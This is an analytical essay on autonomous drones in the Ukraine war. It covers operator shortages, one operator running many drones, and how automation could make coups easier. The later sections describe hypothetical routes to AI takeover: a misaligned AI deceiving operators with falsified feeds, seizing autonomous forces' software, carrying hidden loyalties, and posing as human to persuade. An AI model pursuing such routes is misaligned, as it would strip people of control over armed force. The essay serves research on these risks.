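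Besides jamming, a shortage of pilots gives an army reason to automate target selection, even when the link to the drone works. The enemy also hunts drone pilots, and a drone that needs no pilot after launch exposes fewer people to attack.

### Drones said to have chosen their own targets

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said drones had selected and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. He told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had tested ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the operators had no connection or video, and that "everything it sees will be killed".

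Nobody watched the attacks, but crews later sent piloted drones over the area, and Kokhanovskyy summarised what they found as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that no one has published video or other direct proof. Artillery, a mine or an ordinary drone could also have killed the soldiers and wrecked the truck, since the area was fiercely contested. If the claim is right, ten drones killed two soldiers and destroyed one truck, so most of them apparently achieved nothing.

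Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). 24 Kanal reports that Ukraine bans letting AI make the final decision to strike. This is more plausible than the Small Wars Journal article's claim that Ukraine prohibits AI during the final stage of an interception, which can't be literally true because Ukraine has put terminal guidance on thousands of drones. 24 Kanal also quotes a Ukrainian major, Danylo Polozhukhno, as saying that his soldiers use automatic tracking and final-approach guidance but no drones that choose and strike targets without an operator.

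Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in looser rules. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants the rules changed and is building a 64-drone battery that intercepts other drones but still needs a person at the last step. He had a reason to exaggerate how well the test worked, but he also admitted to something his government says it doesn't do. Tom's Hardware reports that other officials at the same press event said the government was discussing more flexible rules with defence companies.

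Stronger evidence of autonomous targeting later came from a Russian attack. On 6 July 2026, a small Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, cites Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team who examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

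Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators recovered an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer with stored images of the terrain, and code that they said showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise. Reporters photographed Nvidia modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians.

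This evidence for autonomous target selection is stronger than Kokhanovskyy's account, but it comes largely from Ukrainian officials, and independent experts would need to examine the code to confirm it. Small Wars Journal warned that autonomous attacks might leave investigators without operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, the onboard computer partly made up for the lack of such records.

Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts consider the three deaths the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. But a person had chosen the target, a petrol station. The drone hit a wall while trying to reach it, and the explosion killed people nearby, so the software probably didn't choose the victims. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a lawyer could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous if the operators had selected the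 station's tanks as a specific group of targets.

Jamming didn't require autonomy here either. A petrol station doesn't move, so the Russians could have programmed its coordinates and used visual navigation to get there. Recognising a propane tank let them aim more precisely within the site.

Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. In October, UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* quoted Serhiy Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on defence technology, as saying that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of these Molniyas a day in the sector. They could navigate by landmarks and carry out certain tasks without constant contact with an operator. That description doesn't show how many chose their own targets. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that Ukraine has tested its own target-selecting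 systems in occupied Crimea. Meduza had seen no reports of deaths from those tests.

The Russians who programmed the Zaporizhzhia drone knew they were sending it to a petrol station in a city, which gave them a reason to refuse before launch. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the people who launched his quadcopters could refuse to take part in the test, but, like soldiers launching a V2U, they couldn't spare a particular person who was wounded or trying to surrender.

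## Too few operators and one operator for many vehicles

A Ukrainian bomber drone may take 25 minutes to reach a Russian position, a few minutes to attack it and another 25 minutes to fly home. If software flies it there and back, one pilot can look after several drones, which appeals to an army short of pilots. But several drones may then be ready to strike at once, and the pilot can study only one target at a time.

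### How many people a drone needs

Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist. One of them may be a spotter, who fits the explosive before take-off. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds drivers, engineers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare. A spotter can stop a flight by refusing to fit the explosive, just as a pilot can by refusing to take off. But Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025) suggests that a commander could train a replacement in two weeks.

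Pilots take longer to train. Ukrainian recruits get 51 days of basic training. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) reports that future drone operators then spend five weeks at a training centre, and that the 1st Azov Corps gives its own another three to four weeks. An Azov pilot therefore needs 107 to 114 days of training, not counting any wait for a place. Interviewees commonly estimated that the pilot's skill decides up to 80% of a mission's success, though trainers and manufacturers have reasons to stress the value of training. A commander can hand a pilot's goggles to somebody else within a minute, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the results may be much worse.

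Ukraine used about 20 times as many drones a month in 2025 as in 2024, according to Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre. The number of operators Ukraine trains is less clear. The defence ministry counted just over 5,000 in 2025, according to UNN's *In 2025, Ukraine trained over 5,000 drone operators*, but Matlack and Gill report that three non-profits have together trained more than 250,000 people since 2022. The larger figure covers many skills, including engineering and mission planning, and the ministry's figure probably leaves out some schools.

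Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, wants to hit more Russian infantry before they reach the front. He wrote that he would need to add at least three times as many crews as he has, according to a news report reposted by the blog News Controller (2026). Airforce Technology's *Ukraine wants 15,000 recruits to help create drone ‘kill zone’* reports that Ukraine began looking for 15,000 recruits for drone units in April 2026, though some of the jobs are for analysts and camouflage specialists.

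Ukraine can't expect to have more operators than Russia. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said Russia had about 80,000 troops in drone units and planned to have 165,500 in 2026 and almost 210,000 by 2030 (Long War Journal, *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units*, 2026). Russia may miss these targets because it has too few places to train people and also needs recruits for its assault units.

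The Russian defence ministry promises volunteers that they will serve only in drone units. Long War Journal explains that the ministry is trying to counter stories of commanders forcing drone pilots into assault roles. The threat of being sent on assaults would make it much harder for a pilot to refuse a strike, but it also frightens off recruits, so Russia now has a reason to give it up. It is unclear whether commanders will keep the promise.

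Each side also hunts the other's operators. Russia's elite Rubicon drone teams look for Ukrainian crews, according to the Kyiv Independent. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia's drone nests* reports that Brovdi made Russian crews priority targets when he took command. Distance helps operators survive. Lasar's Group, a heavy-bomber unit in Ukraine's National Guard, has lost only 16 people in three years, which DroneXL (2026) attributes to remote piloting. Its pilots can control drones by satellite from almost 40 miles away, so its losses are a poor guide to those of FPV teams in dugouts near the front.

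The US Air Force has had trouble keeping drone pilots for years. Two years after it cut its daily drone flights for lack of crews, it was offering drone pilots up to $35,000 a year to stay, the same as fighter pilots. They can still get a bonus in fiscal year 2026, when the maximum for any role is $50,000, according to SlashGear's *The US Air Force Has A Pricey Tactic To Address Pilot Shortages*. Military Times' *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum* (2026) gives an official shortage of 2,000 pilots and an expert's unofficial estimate of 2,400. Both figures are for pilots in general, so the current shortage of drone pilots can't be worked out from them.

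A shortage gives some protection to an operator who refuses a strike. Her commander has fewer people to replace her with and loses a skilled pilot if he punishes her by sending her away. But she may also find it harder to refuse when soldiers in a trench depend on her and no other crew is free to help them. An army can relieve the shortage by training more operators or by giving each one more drones. If it gives each one more drones, fewer people can refuse.

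### What the operator still does

Pasika, the Ukrainian system whose drones circle until they get a target, mostly leaves the choice of target to its operator. According to Hambling (2025), in *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, the operator marks an area on a map for each drone and launches them together or one after another. The software keeps the drones apart on the way. The operator can then switch between their video feeds, pick a target and either fly the attack manually or let terminal guidance finish it.

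The founders of Sine Engineering, which makes Pasika, say it isn't an autonomous swarm. One of them claims it makes crews three to five times as efficient, which could mean more strikes per hour, more per person or something else. A National Guard operator told The Economist that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. Such an assault also forces the operator to judge many targets quickly.

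Pasika can also send bombers to bomb buildings and firing positions that somebody located earlier. A person has chosen the target, but perhaps nobody looks at it again before the bombs fall.

Lasar's Group assigns up to five bombers to one pilot. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that software plans the bombers' routes and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike. She can carry out the attacks one after another, so she has a chance to look at every target.

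Ukrainian crews have begun to deliver supplies in much the same way. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), the operator marks an area, the software calculates routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control only in the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, though it may also have had more drones or better weather. A supply run requires no decision about whether to kill, but the same controls can be used for an attack. Pasika's operators already use one setup for deliveries, minelaying and bombing.

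Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, automates more of the mission. Typically, a scout drone and two bombers attack a Russian position. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which the operator marks a search area and commands the drones to attack once they have located a target. The scout identifies the target and plots a route, and the bombers determine when to release their bombs. The Decoder adds that the drones also determine which of them will strike.

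But The Straits Times reports that the operator uses the scout to find the target, and Firstpost reports Swarmer's assurance that humans ultimately authorise strikes. These accounts may all be accurate, because "authorise" could mean that the operator approves a target after seeing it on the scout's video, or that she approves in advance an attack on whatever the scout finds. She can spare a particular person only if she sees the target before the bombers attack.

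Cherevko reports that Swarmer's software cut the crew for three drones from nine people to a planner, a navigator and an operator. One Ukrainian unit had used it more than 100 times by September 2025. Other units had launched up to eight drones together, and Swarmer had tested groups of up to 25. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a figure of 690 drones in a single swarm, but that is more than 80 times the largest combat launch Cherevko reports.

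The Russian state corporation Rostec claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Supercam-based attack drones. The first drone to detect a target sends the information to the others, and they strike simultaneously, according to Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026). Software can set the order of attack and choose which drone will check the damage, without the operator. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, mentions no human approval of the target, but it may have left that out. The article describes a test and gives no evidence of combat use.

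Russia's V2U drones coordinate more simply, by recognising the colours of one another's wings. The Straits Times reports that a red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next, but if the orange drone sees the red one miss, it attacks the red one's target instead. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead can attack out of turn, and those behind may follow it.

In 2017, the US Army was testing software that let a helicopter crew member control up to three drones, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *New Army technology enables simultaneous multiple drone control* (2017). In January 2026, the Pentagon released a video from a programme called Swarm Forge, in which several FPV drones hit targets in quick succession. The operator selects a target, and software from the American company Auterion carries out the rest of the attack. Auterion's chief, Lorenz Meier, told The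 Droning Company that software handles most of the task "while humans make the decisions".

RUSI points out that people who picture clouds of attack drones in a Chinese invasion of Taiwan sometimes have light shows in mind, which are entirely pre-programmed. A few people can run a show with a thousand drones because nobody has to decide anything after takeoff. An attack on moving troops would need people or software to make new decisions during the flight.

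### The fan-out formula

Roboticists use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person can manage:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it needs attention. After dealing with one vehicle, she can attend to others during its neglect time. Dividing the neglect time by the interaction time gives the number of others she can deal with before she has to return to the first. Adding 1 for the first vehicle gives the total she can handle.

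Suppose a bomber flies itself for 50 minutes of a round trip and needs its pilot for five minutes over the target. During those 50 minutes the pilot can attend to ten other bombers, so she can handle 11 in total. Lasar's Group assigns each pilot at most five bombers, so a pilot whose bombers arrive at different times should have some time for a second look.

Better software raises the number of vehicles one person can control by lengthening neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can run without attention. RUSI cites a 2007 study that predicted one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and says controlling 100 is possible today. But if each of the 100 needs 30 seconds of attention, one round takes the operator 50 minutes, and each vehicle runs unattended for nearly all of that time.

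The formula also works for judging targets. Suppose five drones will reach five different targets in 60 seconds, and a proper check of one target takes 30 seconds. The operator can check two, and if the drones don't wait for her, the other three strikes go unchecked. She must start her last check within the first 30 seconds, so the neglect time for a decision is 30 seconds. The formula gives 30 / 30 + 1 = 2.

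| The operator's job | Neglect time | Interaction time | Vehicles or strikes she can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an FPV drone by hand | None | The whole flight | 1 |
| Lining up attacks for bombers that fly themselves there and back | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 |
| Looking after FPV drones that fly themselves for ten minutes at a time | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 |
| Checking targets that the drones will all reach in 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 |

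The same person could therefore supervise 21 drones on their way to the front but judge only two of their targets when the drones all arrive at once. Even two is optimistic, because she will finish only one check in the minute if she needs ten seconds to get her bearings each time she switches video feeds.

The number of targets matters more than the number of drones. One check may be enough when an operator's five drones are all attacking the same tank, but she needs five checks if they are attacking five men in different parts of a village.

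A unit can complete all five checks by slowing down or using more people. The operator needs 150 seconds to check five targets, so the last drone would have to circle for 90 seconds, using 2.5 kilometres of its range at 100 kilometres an hour. The unit could instead launch the drones 30 seconds apart. If they must all strike within the same minute, three people could check the targets, and one of them could also supervise the flights. The unit would then need two fewer people than if each drone had its own pilot, a much smaller saving than it makes on bombers that arrive one by one.

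### Sharing out the flying or the decision

Operators can still refuse a strike when software flies the drone to the target area. The pilot in Lasar's Group can decline to line up an attack, and a Pasika operator can leave a drone circling until its battery runs low. Five strikes need five decisions even if one operator makes them all, but the commander then has to persuade only one person. Operators lose the chance to refuse when software decides whether to attack a target, or when they have so many decisions to make that some strikes go ahead without a decision from them.

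Swarms can blur this distinction. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) says that systems like Swarmer's move some decisions from the operator to the network. If the network decides only which of two bombers goes first, it takes over nothing the operator would want to refuse. The shift matters more if the bombers choose the moment of release, because someone could walk into the trench after she has approved the strike.

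Swarm software may also undo a refusal. Auterion's program automatically sends another drone after a target if the first one is lost. In an ordinary FPV team, a pilot who secretly steers her drone into a field spares the target at least until another crew can launch. In a swarm, the software might count her drone as lost and send the next one within seconds. To spare the target, she would have to cancel the attack openly, and the program would need to have an option for doing so.

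In *Achtung—Swarm!*, Bolen (2025), a US Army major, proposes leaving far more of the decision to drones. A regiment of 1,012 drones, including groups of 100 cheap attack drones, would move ahead of human troops, and commanders would set up zones in which drones could select and attack targets without a human. Bolen wants to cut the time from detection to attack to seconds, but an operator who spent 30 seconds on each drone's target would need 50 minutes to check one group of 100.

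Bolen's proposal includes aircraft that would let people control or redirect the regiment, but it would also allow the regiment to launch without human approval if it detected signs of an enemy first strike. The proposal is one officer's idea rather than American policy, and Bolen says today's drones can't do what it requires. The largest experiments he cites, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, used up to 250 air and ground vehicles for jobs such as reconnaissance and sealing off an area.

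For now, somebody usually has to prepare and launch every drone. According to Euromaidan Press, Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's Nemesis brigade warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and takes more people. Hambling describes plans that could change this, including uncrewed stations where drones recharge themselves and sites near the front with hundreds or thousands of FPV drones in place. A spotter could still refuse to arm those drones, but she might have to decide weeks before anyone knew their targets.

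### Doubts about swarms

Few swarms have been used in Ukraine, and those have been small. The Decoder describes Ukraine's use of them as routine, but RUSI says that nobody has used swarms there on a meaningful scale. They may be counting different things, since a unit can use a scout and two bombers every night, which is routine but far smaller than a swarm of a hundred. Militarnyi reserves the word for drones that adapt as a group, for example by reassigning targets after losses. By that standard, hundreds of Russian long-range drones on pre-programmed routes count as a large salvo rather than a swarm.

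In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, 117 FPV drones attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia. Militarnyi credits the operation to 18 months of human planning rather than cooperation between the drones. An army can therefore attack on a large scale without swarm software if it has the people to prepare the attack.

Larger swarms are difficult because the drones have to exchange data while they fly, and at one stage Swarmer's drones sent one another so much that they overloaded their network. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away. Cost is also a problem. Sine's chief executive estimates that an AI drone able to find and destroy a target in a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night-time FPV drone that can lock on to a target. He also says that reconnaissance, rather than attack,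 accounts for 70% to 80% of the current need for autonomy.

Yaroslav Azhniuk heads The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1 guidance module. He calls swarms "completely overrated" and thinks they attract attention because they make a good science fiction story. blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) reports that he sees them as only one option in a much wider development. But he wants "complete and massively scalable autonomy", which he compares to the project that built the first atomic bomb. According to The Straits Times, his company hopes to enable vast numbers of drones that fly and find targets on their own. Operators would have no more chance to refuse strikes by a thousand drones that each choose a target separately than by a swarm of a thousand, so his doubts about swarms are no reason to expect that people will keep deciding whether to strike.

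Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, wants people to keep choosing targets. He told the news agency AFP that several of his company's drones can fly to an area by themselves, where human pilots then attack manually or operators select targets for the drones to attack. He said the technology was "certainly not yet at the point" where Swarmer could trust it to judge whether a target was relevant.

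Fink's description gives the operator more say than Cherevko's, in which the scout identifies the target. The descriptions may differ because the company has changed its system since 2025, or because different units use it differently. Fink's reason for keeping people in control is partly that the software isn't good enough, and that reason will weaken if the software improves. A brigade with 25 drones and three people to run them would then have a strong motive to ask Swarmer for a version that chooses its own targets.

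## Few operators, coups and AI takeover

If three people can run a brigade's 25 drones, a commander who wants to use them for a crime has to win over three people instead of 25. This matters most for crimes that take a lot of force, such as a coup, in which a small group illegally seizes control of the state.

### How much force a few people hold

Drone units make up 2.5% of Ukraine's armed forces but, by their own count, caused about a third of Russia's losses in the year to June 2026. Reuters reports both figures in *Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* but says it could not verify the data. ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), from a Ukrainian military news agency, puts the branch at 3% of the military. On these numbers, the average member of the drone forces causes 16 to 20 times as many Russian losses as the average member of the rest of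 the armed forces. In March 2026, Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* reported that Brovdi's own brigade claimed to have caused about a sixth of Russian losses.

More recent figures are similar. According to UA.News' *New Record* (2026), the branch counted 20,025 Russians killed or wounded in November 2026, or 29% of the 68,104 losses Ukraine claimed for the month. Both numbers come from Ukraine's military, which has an interest in reporting high Russian losses.

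Drone crews could do less alone than casualty figures suggest, because they rely on infantry to hold the ground in front of them and on their branch's engineers, programmers and analysts. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) gives the average distance to a target that autumn as 3.55 kilometres. Crews can kill soldiers at that distance, but they can't occupy a parliament or run a tax office.

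The crews are also few only compared with the rest of the army. Brovdi wants each strike crew to inflict ten confirmed casualties a month. If every crew had met that target exactly, November's total would have required about 2,000 crews. The branch flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November, or nearly 4,800 a day. Brovdi estimates that he delegates about 90% of combat decisions, according to Fakti.bg's *WSJ*, which retells a Wall Street Journal interview. Thousands of people therefore have some say in whom the branch kills.

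Headquarters can watch what those people do, though. The branch records the time, place, target and result of each operation, with video to check the hit. A crew that keeps declining shots will probably miss its ten casualties, which its commanders can see, but so will a crew in bad weather or a quiet sector.

Britain's Reaper force was far smaller. The University of Portsmouth's *Killing by Drone* puts it at around 400 staff in 2018, withholding the exact number for security reasons. Even if all of them had been aircrew, they would have formed only 133 crews of three. Between August 2014 and December 2020, the force launched 985 missiles and bombs against Islamic State, about 13 a month.

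Drone forces can grow. Brovdi plans to double his branch to 5% of the army. Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026) reports that, by his account, Russia's drone crews and units passed 100,000 people in spring 2026. A larger force spreads the power to kill among more people, but it also gives a commander more replacements for anyone who refuses.

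### How replacements weaken a refusal

Suppose a leader orders drone crews to attack their own country's parliament, and each crew has a 10% chance of obeying. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows the true figure for such a blatantly unlawful order. If the crews decide independently, the chance that at least k of n crews obey is

P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n − i), adding up the terms from i = k to i = n

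where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i crews out of n.

Suppose each crew independently has a 10% chance of obeying. If the plan needs five particular crews, the chance that all five obey is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If any five of 20 crews will do, the plan succeeds about 4% of the time. If any one of the 20 can do the whole job, the plan fails only when all 20 refuse. The chance of that is 0.9^20, or 12%, so the plan succeeds 88% of the time. If any five of 200 crews will do, the plan fails less than once in 100,000 attempts.

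The crews are equally principled in every case, but the cases differ in how many crews the leader needs and how many substitutes are available. Major Rynearson's refusal in 2011 didn't stop his squadron's mission, because others could fly it.

Stronger principles among crews can offset a leader's having more crews to choose from. If each crew has only a 1% chance of obeying, a leader with 200 crews has about a 5% chance of finding five willing ones, close to the chance with 20 crews that are each 10% likely to obey.

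Giving each operator more drones can greatly raise the chance that enough operators obey. Suppose the leader's plan needs 50 drones from a fleet of 200, and on average a tenth of operators would obey. If each drone has its own operator, 50 of the 200 operators have to obey, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. If each operator controls ten drones, five of 20 have to obey, and the chance is about 4%. The leader needs a quarter of the operators in both cases, but in a group of 20 that is only three more willing people than average, while in a group of 200 it is 30 more, which is far less likely.

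These calculations leave out the possibility that a crew will refuse and report the plot. Suppose the leader approaches crews one at a time, and each crew that refuses has a 5% chance of reporting him to someone who can stop him. Each approach then has a 10% chance of winning the crew over and a 4.5% chance of exposing him. Otherwise the crew refuses and keeps quiet, and he tries the next one. Before anyone reports him, he therefore finds one willing crew 69% of the time (10 / 14.5) and five about 16% of the time. His success was nearly certain with 200 crews to choose from when none would report him, but with this risk of exposure, even an unlimited supply of crews wouldn't raise his chance above about 16%.

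If crews that refuse a coup plotter report him only 1% of the time, his chance of finding five willing crews rises to 65%. A crew that refuses without reporting him does little more than delay him while he asks another.

### Crews don't decide separately

Real crews share commanders, training, news and fears, so their decisions aren't independent. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, the researcher draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain coups. According to Singh, soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath among their own people and to be on the winning side. Each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do, so plotters try to make everybody believe that the coup has already succeeded.

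Suppose, for example, that in four coup attempts out of five, the crews expect failure and none of them obeys. In the fifth, they all believe that the leader has won, and each has a 50% chance of obeying. On average, each crew still obeys 10% of the time.

| Crews available | Willing crews needed | Chance if crews decide independently | Chance if crews share a belief about who is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
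| 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | 88% | 20% |
| 200 | 5 | Over 99.99% | 20% |

The shared belief hurts a leader who needs only one crew, but it helps a leader who needs many. Once he has 20 crews, finding more hardly matters, because his success depends on whether the belief takes hold. A crew that refuses early and openly could prevent that, so its refusal might matter much more than the loss of its firepower.

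Operators may not stop a coup just by refusing to take part. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed with 10% of the forces loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing. An operator who puts down her controls and goes home would be part of that 90%.

A leader can also choose loyal supporters as operators, who can still refuse but are less likely to. If he fills 20 crews with them, and each crew has an independent 50% chance of obeying, he will find at least five willing crews more than 99% of the time.

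Shared influences can also work against him. Lee found that RAF Reaper operators received no ethics training designed for their job, and that more than half of the crew members in his first study had no clear framework for deciding whether a strike was ethical. In 2018, he taught the ethics of remote warfare to 80% of the crews over two training days. If such teaching makes people less willing to obey an unlawful order, it affects most of the force at once. The University of Portsmouth's account of the training, written to demonstrate the impact of Lee's research, relies on praise from the force's commander and two crew members, and doesn't report whether crews refused more strikes afterwards.

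### Would automation make a coup easier?

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that it would in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies advanced AI. The part of their argument that concerns armed force has four premises:

1. Seizing power by force takes armed people.
2. Some of those people would refuse to help.
3. The plotters can't get round the people who refuse.
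4. Automation removes the need for those people.

If all four are true, one person with enough automated weapons could seize power without any human supporters. Nobody has carried out such a coup. The argument is about AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025, including AI that controls robots that could fully replace human soldiers.

Some leaders have taken over a state without deploying soldiers. Davidson cites Venezuela, which he describes as a healthy democracy that gradually became authoritarian. In such a takeover, a head of state fills the courts and legislature with loyalists until nobody can restrain him. Forethought accepts that AI could help a leader do this without automated weapons, for instance by giving him better political advice or replacing reluctant officials.

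But such a leader may eventually face protesters who refuse to disperse, and then it matters whether armed people will obey him. Davidson imagines a president who increasingly ignores the checks on his power because he can send drones to clear any protest. He might never need to kill anyone, since people who know what he could do may not resist. The first premise therefore holds for military coups and probably for the last stage of many gradual takeovers.

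Soldiers have often gone along with coups. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in each the plotters found enough people to carry it out. But Davidson and his co-authors point out that mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt, which they attribute to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson adds that Donald Trump had friction with the American military when he wanted its help to deter protests.

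The rarity of coups in these countries is only indirect evidence that soldiers are reluctant to join one, because few officers there may want to overthrow the government. Still, a general who expects his soldiers to refuse has a good reason not to attempt a coup. The known refusals by drone crews mostly concern doubtful targets abroad, so they don't show whether crews would refuse to take part in a coup. Crews would probably be more reluctant to attack their own parliament, but nobody knows how much more.

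Plotters can often work around people who refuse, as the number of replacements needed suggests. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. This is a problem for the third premise, because if refusal is already weak protection, automation removes less than the argument implies.

However, getting round people who refuse takes time, leaves witnesses and gives other units a chance to see that the plotters lack support. The new rulers also need people afterwards. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government. More accurately, then, plotters can get round refusals, but only with some difficulty and risk. The argument still works with this weaker premise, but automation then makes a coup easier instead of making it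 possible for the first time.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend on the evidence from today's drones. Even a drone that picks its own target needs people to prepare and launch it. Davidson himself doubts that one small group could easily control a whole automated military, because it would probably contain hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment. Military security staff would also be looking for foreign tampering and might discover a domestic plot.

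But a plotter may need only a few battalions, not the whole military. And many of the remaining workers, like a spotter who arms a drone weeks in advance, do their jobs too early to refuse a particular order. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about full automation, but also expects competition or the threat of war to rush them.

Designers could try to train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as human operators can. Forethought recommends this but gives reasons a military might resist. Today's systems follow instructions, and their operators are responsible for following the law. Commanders may not trust software to decide which orders are legal. A president could also insist that, as commander-in-chief, he is entitled to machines that obey him. Davidson thinks this would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out.

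In an interview for AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use AI to stop the plotter. Davidson answered that AI advice wouldn't give them control of the robots. If the government owns the hardware and installs software loyal to the president, his opponents can't install their own.

Forethought also describes coups in which the leader's control is hidden. Someone at an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, and the military could then buy them without knowing. Or a group with much better hacking ability than anyone else could take over automated forces that other people command. In both cases the official chain of command might look sound. Human operators, if they had not been replaced, would have noticed orders that made no sense to them.

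Forethought calls the risk of a coup by one or a few people using AI "alarmingly high". Past coups are no test of that judgement, because they all relied on human soldiers. Forethought's argument is still a good reason to care whether an army automates only the steering of its drones or also the choice of targets.

### If the plotter is an AI system

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Some researchers fear that a very capable misaligned system would try to take power from people altogether. This risk is also hypothetical, as no AI system is known to have taken over a military force.

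Human operators would be an obstacle to an AI attempting a takeover. If they controlled every weapon remotely, the AI would have to persuade them, deceive them or have somebody replace them.

Evidence on AI persuasion is mixed. Davidson was surprised by an experiment in which AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum scored far better than most people's. Filan said the University of Zurich researchers who ran it probably wouldn't publish it, because the AI had posed as a human in breach of the forum's rules. Changing a stranger's opinion online is also much easier than getting a pilot to fire on her own government. An AI could approach far more operators than a human plotter could, but each of them might report the approach.

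Deception could work better, because an operator who sees a falsified feed doesn't know that there is anything to refuse. It also removes much of the protection that comes from having many operators. Suppose each of 20 crews has its own source of information and a 10% chance of seeing through the deception. The chance that at least one crew does so is 88%. If all 20 rely on the same false picture, that chance could stay close to 10%, however many crews there are.

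An AI could replace the operators only if it had authority over staff, or if someone with that authority followed its suggestions. It might also recommend that the military replace its operators with software, and could give true reasons, such as a shortage of pilots.

A hostile AI could use an autonomous force by taking control of its software, since there would be no human operators to refuse its orders. Protecting such a force is therefore largely a matter of computer security. Forethought warns that if AI from a single developer designs most of a military's systems, many of them may share the same weaknesses. More varied systems might hinder a hostile AI as well as a human planning a coup.

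People might also hand control to AI. Forethought describes a leader who stages a successful coup with AI that only seems loyal to him, and the AI later takes power from him. Davidson thinks a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army, so this danger comes from leaders who wrongly trust their systems.

Filan hoped that fear of this outcome would deter plotters. He argued that a company that can build an AI with a hidden loyalty to its boss ought to worry that the AI is hiding goals of its own. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company might trust its own tests. But he agreed that a company worried about misalignment would be slower to push its AI into the military, which would make a coup less likely.

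Drone operators could block only some of the ways an AI might gain power. If it gained power through money, political influence or control of power stations, the operators would have no order to refuse.

### When the operators are the danger

A small group with a lot of firepower could also misuse it on its own initiative. In June 2023, the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his fighters towards Moscow, then called off the march. Filan cited this in the interview as almost a coup by mercenaries. Prigozhin's men weren't drone operators, but their march shows that a force much smaller than the regular army can threaten a government if its members are loyal to their own commander.

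Drone crews would have trouble doing the same thing alone, because they need other people to supply them and to hold the buildings they attack. Crews that fly by satellite or over a mobile phone network can also lose their drones if the government cuts the connection, a weakness that a group with autonomous weapons doesn't have.

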